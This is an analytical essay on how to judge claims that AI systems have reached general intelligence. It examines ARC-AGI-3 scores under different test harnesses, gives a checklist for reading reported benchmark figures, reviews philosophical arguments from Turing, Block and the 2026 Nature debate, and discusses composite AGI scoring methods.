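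With both settings on and no retraining, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives one result for the two changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown. It also didn't rerun GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and some of the weaknesses ARC Prize diagnosed in the spring may have been real. Still, one would expect a model that loses its reasoning after every move to be unable to build on a level it had won.

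François Chollet of ARC Prize largely accepted the point. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general settings open to every customer but ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". He said different settings for different companies would create "a potential parity issue", but he could accept that if testers reported the settings and the cost.

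The Decoder's headline shows how easily a comparison can mix scores earned under different conditions. The 30.2% that Sol supposedly beat was Claude Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one level of reasoning effort. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, in OpenAI's own harness. The two sets differ in difficulty, although ARC Prize's April paper calls the public games easier and its current testing policy calls them harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. The evidence didn't settle which model played better.

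A more elaborate harness raised Sol's score further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and plan with the program. Sol then scored 95.35%. Part of the gain came from using higher reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. The same trained network had scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same 25 games within about a month.

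### Astra's two scores in September

By the time Astra came out, ARC Prize had decided to report two conditions. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in both, at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are to the nearest $100:

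| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at its best in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. One plausible explanation is that a model that keeps its conclusions needs less reasoning before each move because it doesn't have to reconstruct the game every time. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the difference between 98.0%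 and 99.9% may be chance. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for a human attempt. Astra needed fewer moves than people on 96% of levels in a separate run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%. People usually quote that finding alongside the 99.9% score.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

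The comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, was between Astra in the adapter and Sol in the Standard harness. The Next Web printed it too, then corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold rise within two months. The headline overstates the harness's role, since the harness can't play the games without a model. In July, Sol reached 38.3% with help much like the adapter's, although on the public games.

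OpenAI's own figure for Astra also changed, from 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published post, according to The Next Web. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI has a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would help readers whichever explanation is right.

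### The scores of November

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. It gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and that the best score in the Standard harness was Fable 5.2's 81.2%. So every higher figure in the list must come from another condition, presumably the adapter.

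| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | Not known | 99.1% (inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but Fable 5.2 leads without it. The adapter scores are now so near the maximum that they hardly separate the models, while the standard scores still span more than 30 points. Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.78% in July with GPT-6's 99.95% in September on ARC Prize's list repeats the mistaken comparison from Astra's launch, because the first score comes from the Standard harness and the second from the adapter. OpenAI's models did improve very quickly in the Standard harness alone, from 0.43% in spring to 7.8%, 62.7% and then 70.3%.

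Much smaller models can do well with enough engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's competition that ran for nine hours on one graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It used a compressed version of the open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a harness built on OpenAI's Codex. Each agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. It would be odd to call 75.56% "Qwen's score", and even less justified to conclude that Qwen is smarter than Astra because 75.56% is more than 62.7%.

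### Which harness gives the fair score

ARC Prize says that its Standard harness compares models on the same terms, while its second harness, the adapter, shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI wants people to compare models using the second kind of test, because it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way in ChatGPT and Codex.

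OpenAI's argument is good, though the company has an obvious interest in the higher number. An interface that is identical for everyone can still put one model at a disadvantage by removing something that model learned to depend on. The comparison with humans also supports using the adapter. People in the testing center remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and nobody would have called the test a fair measure of their intelligence if it had wiped their memory after every click.

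The case for the Standard harness is that a generally intelligent system should cope with awkward working conditions. Astra could write notes, and a person with a failing memory and a notebook would soon learn to write down everything important. Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that models differ a lot in this skill. The skill also matters outside the games, for example when a model takes over a long job from somebody else's files.

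Astra's 62.7% therefore supports the claim that it plays unfamiliar games far better than Sol did when both rely only on their notes, but it is little guide to what a Codex customer will get. The 99.9% supports the claim that Astra, with memory features any developer can switch on, masters nearly every game of this kind, usually in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. It doesn't show how Astra ranks against a model that ran without those features.

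Neither number shows that Astra is AGI, even under ARC Prize's own definition, which covers every skill a person can learn. Untrained people can learn these games, so a system must be able to learn them to meet the definition, but the games cover only one small family of skills, and the system may still fail on others. ARC Prize wrote in its human study in the spring, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The games were built to expose a gap between people and machines. Now that scores have reached 100%, the gap may have closed, or it may remain in skills the games don't test. Mike Knoop, who cofounded the foundation with Chollet, wrote after Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

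Counting moves can give good evidence that a model behaves as efficiently as a person, but it doesn't establish which ability produced that behavior. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a person and a model can solve a task in similar ways without having formed the same abstractions or revised the same guesses.

### Adding up the results of different systems

Even when each result is reported correctly, people can go wrong by combining results from different systems. For example, a stronger internal model, not Astra, found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, as the AGI Society pointed out, so the discovery is evidence about that model and about what OpenAI can build. Astra put the argument into a form that a computer can check, which is useful evidence about its ability to verify mathematics. It was tempting to credit Astra with the discovery too, because a system that masters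 new games, runs a computer and solves a famous problem in mathematics sounds very general.

Identifying the system that earned a result matters more for claims of general intelligence than for most claims, because generality is about what one system can do. If one model can prove theorems and another can play games, no system has yet shown both abilities. If a company connected the two and sold them as a single product, it would be fair to judge them together, but someone would have to test the combination. It might choose the wrong model for a job or lose information between them.

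Product names can lead to the same error. ARC Prize lists 99.95% for "GPT-6", with three models, Astra, Sol and Luna, in the same row. Astra earned that score, so a reader who buys access to Luna because of that row is relying on another model's result. Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% for two Claude models together. Opus 4.8 played every game first, and Fable 5 replayed the ones that had gone badly.

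### A checklist for reported scores

GPT-6 Astra achieved its best result, 99.9%, in one run on the 55 semi-private games. It used high reasoning effort and OpenAI's context features, without code execution, and the run cost $18,817. Few headlines have room for all these details, but readers can look for each one before relying on a score.

- **Model.** Find the exact name and version, and check whether the public can use it. If several models contributed, the score belongs to the combination.
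- **Harness.** Find out who built it, whether they had seen the tasks, and what it keeps from one step to the next.
- **Settings and tools.** Check the reasoning effort and any access to code or the web. According to The Next Web, OpenAI raised Sol's published score on another test, ExploitBench, from 5.5% to 11.5%, a figure from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.
- **Tasks.** Look for the name of the task set, and whether developers could practice on it.
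- **Attempts.** A single run may be lucky or unlucky, and the best of several will look better than a typical one.
- **Budget.** Note the cost, the time allowed and the point at which the tester stopped a failing run.
- **Scale.** Find out what 0% and 100% mean. On ARC-AGI-3, a system can clear every level and still score 25%.
- **Comparison.** Make sure that the rival model or the human group did the same tasks under the same conditions. If they didn't, look for a pair of scores that match, even if the difference between them is less impressive.

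## Deciding whether good performance shows general intelligence

A listener who knows which definition a speaker is using and which system earned the result still has to decide whether answering well shows that the system is intelligent. Philosophers have argued over that question since 1950. Much of the argument is about what produced the answers, which a test score doesn't record. Also, an argument that a system has one of the abilities people mean by "intelligence" often doesn't show whether it has the others.

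### Turing's test and its judges

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced it with his imitation game, in which a machine competes with a hidden person to convince a judge that it is the human. He was asking about thinking, not general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after its title.

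The judge in a Turing test may ask about anything, so a pass is some evidence of breadth as well as fluency, but the result also depends on the judge. Erika Johnson, who writes for UC San Diego, reports that researchers there found in March 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. They took the actual people for human much less often. A perfect imitation would have been judged human only as often as the people were, so the judges were probably relying on signs of humanity that the model displayed better than people do.

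### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argued that no test of behavior can define intelligence. Block first improved such a test, because its judges might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or accept a mindless one. Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, chose many of its replies by ranking keywords. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so a remark containing both words got a question about fathers. Yet the secretary of Eliza's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

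Block removed the judge from the Turing test and assumed for the sake of argument that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also stopped requiring a system to actually pass the test, because an intelligent person who is paralyzed or pretending to be stupid would fail. Under his revised definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

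Block then described a machine that meets this definition. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers records every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply, including any clever puns.

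Nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. With about 100 sentences in an hour, the number of conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is testing a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

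### What the example proves about real systems

Block's machine shows that intelligence differs from intelligent behavior, and that how a system produces its answers can matter. But it rules out only one kind of process, and doesn't show that an intelligent system must work like a brain. Block imagines Martians who trade with people and enjoy human films but process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

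Block's imagined lookup machine doesn't show that good answers are poor evidence of intelligence, because no real system can store 10^1500 conversations. If a real system replies sensibly to a long series of questions that nobody foresaw, it can't be looking up whole conversations and must be working out at least some of its replies from a far smaller store. Block accepts that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He suspects that his lookup machine lacks some richness of processing, perhaps to do with applying abstract principles, but admits that he can't say exactly what it is.

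A system that works out some of its replies may still copy others. Block describes a player called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black in one game and white in the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are playing each other, and both games look brilliant. A language model that reproduces a proof from its training text is also copying someone else's work. Solving a problem that nobody has solved before is therefore better evidence that a system worked out its answer than solving a hard exam question with a published answer. The Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's internal model is good evidence in this respect.

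Casual conversation is weaker evidence. Block points out that most people in a long Turing test would get bored, ramble or misread the questions. A machine with a modest stock of recorded conversations and some of Eliza's tricks might do as well.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the size of the lookup table never mattered. He believes language models have shown that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers while being much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. Block's machine is a convincing example of an unintelligent system because he says exactly how it works, and a critic of language models needs an equally damning account of how they work.

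Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, which is closest to what people mean when they ask whether a system understands. His argument does not challenge claims about breadth or skill, since his machine would converse well on any subject for an hour at a time.

### Competence and performance

*Competence* is what a system's underlying abilities would allow it to do, and *performance* is what it does on a particular occasion. The distinction comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky holds that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although they would get tired, lose track or die before the end of a very long one. A test records only performance, so the tester has to infer competence and can overestimate or underestimate it.

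A system can perform well by using a shortcut. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite research on medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If a model gets the right answer without the information a doctor would need, it must be relying on something else, which may be absent in a clinic.

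The same score can justify different conclusions about a person and a model. When someone passes a bar exam, it is reasonable to assume they can do many related things the exam didn't test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against assuming this about a model, because its makers may have tuned it narrowly to that type of question. Their warning is more credible because they are among the strongest defenders of the view that language models are generally intelligent.

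A system can also fail for an incidental reason, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. The scoring rule can hide competence too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe research on tests of five-digit arithmetic, where small models get every answer wrong and large ones suddenly get most right. With easier sums and partial credit for correct digits, scores rise gradually with model size, which shows that the small models had some skill the original test scored as zero.

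Some failures are hard to classify. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* describes asking chatbots to draw a possum with its body parts labeled. The chatbots drew the possum well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. The commenter took this as a sign that the models know text and not the world. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought it was probably an engineering problem, because companies had trained the parts that handle images separately and joined them to the language model later.

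A tester can often check whether a success came from a shortcut or a failure was incidental, which matters because an ingenious skeptic can explain away any success and an ingenious enthusiast any failure. If the system used a shortcut, its score should stay high when the tester removes the information the task is supposed to require, and fall when the tester removes the suspected clue. If the harness caused a failure, the score should rise when somebody fixes the harness, as Sol's did in July.

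### The case that language models were already general

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now widely regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed to do many different things. The chatbots invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that they had crossed a similar threshold because they were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they attempted, the languages they used and the types of input they could handle, such as text and images.

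They could also follow instructions for a task they had never seen. The essay's example is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

This is a good argument for generality, but not for skill. It also supports a limited kind of learning, since the model picks up a new task from a description or a few examples. The claim covers only information tasks that people can describe in words and whose results can be measured, which excludes physical work and many questions of judgment. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig leave out consciousness because, they argue, no discovery about it would change how well a system performs.

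They also distinguish two kinds of criticism. An *empirical* critic predicts that a certain type of system will fail, and is proved wrong if such a system passes a well-made test. A *prescriptive* critic also requires the system to work in a particular way. They reject prescriptive criticism, arguing that an insufficient test should be improved. That is sound advice for evaluators, but it doesn't answer Block, who designed his imaginary machine to pass any conversation test of a known length, including an improved one. They can reply only that nobody will ever encounter such a machine.

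Gary Marcus responded within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing the essay to a 1960s prediction that computer vision would take a summer to solve. Past overconfidence is a reason to examine a new claim closely, but it isn't evidence about what the chatbots could do.

Two of the researchers who helped establish the term AGI remain doubtful, for different reasons. Joscha Bach objects that today's systems are inefficient because they are trained on too much text and use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query. One can accept this and still think they are general and skilled. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a high standard, because a system that could do everything an experienced AI researcher does would easily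 count as skilled by most definitions. His complaint is therefore about originality. It is also one user's impression, and he doesn't say what a creative spark would look like in a test.

### The inference from behavior in the Nature comment

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, makes the fullest recent case that existing models are generally intelligent. It starts from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

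Their main argument is about fairness. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. People infer intelligence from conversation, behavior and problem-solving, with no single decisive test, and the comment says the same method should apply to machines. Johnson lists four things that the authors say general intelligence doesn't require:

- Perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields.
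- Universal mastery, since no person can do every cognitive task.
- A humanlike design, since the brain may be only one way to be intelligent.
- Superintelligence, since people are generally intelligent without it.

These exclusions answer much careless skepticism. A critic who finds one silly mistake has shown only that the system is imperfect, and generally intelligent people make silly mistakes too.

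The comment then sorts the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors held in February that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all of humanity. The Navier–Stokes proof is the sort of result one would look for at the third level.

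Another commenter on Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to in "is it intelligent?", since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. The commenter concludes that there may be no single thing to call intelligent. That seems too strong, because an evaluator can name a version and test it, but the concern is fair for a phrase as loose as "current language models".

### How well the comment answers objections

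The paper answers ten objections, and its answer about bodies is one of the best. It argues that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. This works well against anyone who thinks intelligence requires moving about. Daniel Story objects on Daily Nous that the paper starts from the tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body, and later calls it biased to count the bodily ones. Will Conner adds that bodies may matter because they provide feedback from the world, which Hawking had spent a lifetime getting. The examples show that a system could be intelligent without a body, but not that current models have learned enough without one.

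The comment also gives a strong answer to critics who say that models need far more data than children do. It argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. This is right about skill at chess, but it doesn't address definitions of intelligence based on learning efficiency, such as François Chollet's.

The comment accepts that language models don't form independent goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner thinks that forming new goals in unfamiliar situations may be part of what makes an intelligence general. Whether or not general intelligence requires autonomy, the comment offers no evidence that models have it, so its conclusion isn't a reason to leave a model unsupervised.

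The answer on hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, is less satisfying. The argument is that people also have false memories and biases, and nobody denies that people are intelligent. This shows that errors are compatible with intelligence. But one reader of Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can often tell you where their knowledge runs out, and finds a model's errors much less predictable. Two systems that make the same number of errors can therefore differ greatly in how far people can rely on them.

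The comment also answers the "stochastic parrot" objection, which says that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Unlike many claims about understanding, the objection implies a prediction, which has held up badly. On Leiter Reports in early 2026, one commenter argued that models can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate beyond them, and saw no evidence that they could produce original proofs, but OpenAI's internal model has since produced one. Another commenter had already pointed out that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply. Text varies in so many ways that nearly any new input lies outside the examples in some respect, and nobody can specify the full range of a model's training data.

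### Whether humans and models are comparable black boxes

In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies Nature published, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comment treats both people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, so intelligence is the best available explanation of what people do. But engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains the output, so there is no need to explain it by intelligence as well. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behavior.

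Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, accepts that tracing how a model reached a particular answer is often difficult, but says this makes it complex, not mysterious. But "it predicts the next word" describes what training rewarded, not what the network learned to do to predict well. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

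Vannacci's standard also implies that if neuroscientists worked out the complete mechanism of the brain, nobody would need to call people intelligent, because the mechanism would account for everything people say and do. Most of us would conclude instead that the scientists had discovered how intelligence works. A mechanical explanation rules out intelligence only if the mechanism is of an unintelligent kind, like Block's lookup machine, and Vannacci doesn't show that next-word prediction is that kind of mechanism.

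Maudlin makes a more modest version of the point on Daily Nous. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that a factory has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in an unaided person, because we know a lot about people, but weaker evidence in a machine built to produce humanlike text. This seems right, and it means that a machine should have to pass more varied and less familiar tests than a person, but it doesn't rule out that some test could be enough. The argument applies mostly to understanding, since a model that reliably translates contracts can do so whether or not it understands them as a lawyer does.

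### Same answers, different processes

In their reply to the comment, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could also sort photographs they had never seen, but few would credit the pigeons with flexible reasoning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material was explicitly uncertain.

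The experiment is better evidence than the pigeons because it found a difference in behavior that a cruder test had missed. A critic who can point to such a difference doesn't need to settle what understanding is. Similarly, according to a comment on Leiter Reports, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, supposedly because the models learn from written opinions and judges also act on reasons they don't write down. Such differences are evidence that the models lack depth in particular fields, and newer models may or may not still show them.

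Part of the reply is out of date. It plays down models' proofs of open problems listed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. Obscurity can't explain why the Navier–Stokes problem stayed open, because it is well known. The reply also objects that models lack persistent goals and rely on people to set and check their work, but that is about autonomy, which the Nature comment never claimed they had.

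The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He says the comment's definition is circular, since "cognitive tasks" are just tasks that take intelligence, and so broad that an imitation would satisfy it. He compares it to defining gold as yellow metal, which wouldn't let a miner prove that a nugget isn't pyrite. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so however well they perform, they can only simulate intelligence, as stage magicians can only simulate magic.

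The gold example is a fair criticism of the definition, and it repeats Block's lesson that the outward signs of a thing aren't the thing itself. The comparison with magicians is weaker, because everyone knows that sleight of hand isn't magic, while the two sides disagree about whether computation can amount to reasoning. Neurons respond to chemical and electrical signals rather than to meanings, so Feser needs to identify some further difference between brains and computers. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about real understanding. He accepts that simulations can become increasingly convincing, so he gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular job.

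*Turing cycles* (2026), a short philosophical blog post, criticizes the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This explains why the exchange in Nature settled so little. The comment makes a strong case that current AI has breadth, and depth in many fields, while most of its critics argue for the importance of understanding, reliability or independence.

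### Looking inside the model

If the process matters as well as the answers, it makes sense to look for intelligence inside the network. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked inside Llama-2, a language model made by Meta. They used *linear probes*, which are simple formulas that predict facts about the outside world from the numbers inside a network. The probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the network's internal response to its name. A claim that language models learn literal maps of the world went viral, and some people took it as proof that the models did more than parrot text.

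Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed how easily a similar map can appear. They mixed the coordinates of a list of places half and half with random noise. They put these, along with many random numbers, into a small untrained neural network whose internal connections were random. They fitted a probe to the network's internal activity for some of the places and tested it on the others. The predicted positions formed a rough but recognizable map of the world, although the network had learned nothing.

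In a second example, Altmeyer and colleagues applied a standard statistical method for summarizing data to the interest rates on US government bonds. The first two summary numbers closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to judge the health of the economy, yet nobody thinks the method understands economics. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that meaningful patterns inside a model are not evidence of AGI, and ask researchers to stop presenting them that way.

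The map experiment undermines the step from "a probe can find this information" to "the model understands it", because the information may be in the network without affecting any answer. The experiment doesn't show that Llama-2 has learned no geography. Llama-2 received only names, so it must have stored something about where the places are, while the untrained network received the blurred coordinates as input.

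Researchers can test this by changing the internal pattern and checking whether the model's answers change to match. If altering a model's stored position for Paris also altered its answers about distances and train routes from Paris, that would be evidence that the model uses something like a map. This result would also support the claim that the model has a world model in the Nature comment's sense, which requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. It wouldn't show that the model is good at other tasks, can work without supervision, or has any experience of what a city is.

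## Checking whether one score can stand for general ability

Companies publish dozens of scores for each new model, and a single number would be much easier to use. Researchers have tried two kinds. A composite averages a model's scores on a chosen list of abilities. A general factor is a statistical quantity, calculated from the results of many models, that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. Both are informative, but a composite can hide complete failure at something important, and a general factor describes a group of models rather than any one of them.

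### Ten abilities and one total

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues produced the best-known composite score. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. They chose the abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

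| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

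GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. Researchers call such an uneven pattern of abilities a jagged profile. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for the kind of memory a person needs to recall yesterday's grocery list. (An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.)

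These scores are now old, and anyone who quotes 57% in an argument about Astra is describing a model from the year before. The project's web page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November, reused the published scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. That seems likely, but it is only a forecast.

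### What the total leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and this kind of amnesia would make it much less useful than you would expect from its total. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

The memory score also depends on what a grader counts as part of the system. Developers get around a model's poor memory by giving it a very long text to work from or having it search a store of documents. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and says they can create an illusion of generality. But a system with saved notes could pass some of the paper's memory tests, which check only behavior, such as naming a topic from yesterday's conversation. One grader might give Astra several points for the notes it keeps in Codex, and another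 might give it none. Aguilera Briones lists how to treat memory among the choices that the definition leaves open, along with how to weight and combine the domains.

GPT-5's overall score depends a good deal on how the domains are weighted. If memory storage didn't count, GPT-5 would average 63% over the other nine domains. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, it would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

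A percentage of this kind also doesn't measure how much work remains. GPT-5 is 43 points short of the target, but some of those points may be far harder to gain than others. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances still needed into routine engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and changes as large as the introduction of the pretrained Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A developer might gain the missing points for speed in a few months and those for memory only after years, or the reverse.

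The maximum score in each domain is ten. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that solves famous open problems can't score any higher in that domain. This limit is reasonable in a definition of human-level AI, but it means two systems with the same total may differ enormously in what they can do.

### Changing the kind of average

An ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies ten scores together and takes the tenth root, allows less of this. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, allows less still. Suppose that one system scores 80% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth, while another scores 73% in all ten:

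| Average | Nine domains at 80%, one at 10% | Ten domains at 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 73% | 73% |
| Geometric mean | 65% | 73% |
| Harmonic mean | 47% | 73% |

These systems have the same arithmetic mean, but their harmonic means differ by 26 points. Which average is better depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A student's good marks in history can reasonably offset bad ones in chemistry, but a pilot's skill at navigation can't make up for being unable to land.

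Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence is more like flying, because memory, perception and reasoning depend on one another. Fourati's measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness, *p*:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* is the score in each of *n* domains. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. To avoid picking one value, Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

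$$\text{coherence score}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}M_p\,dp$$

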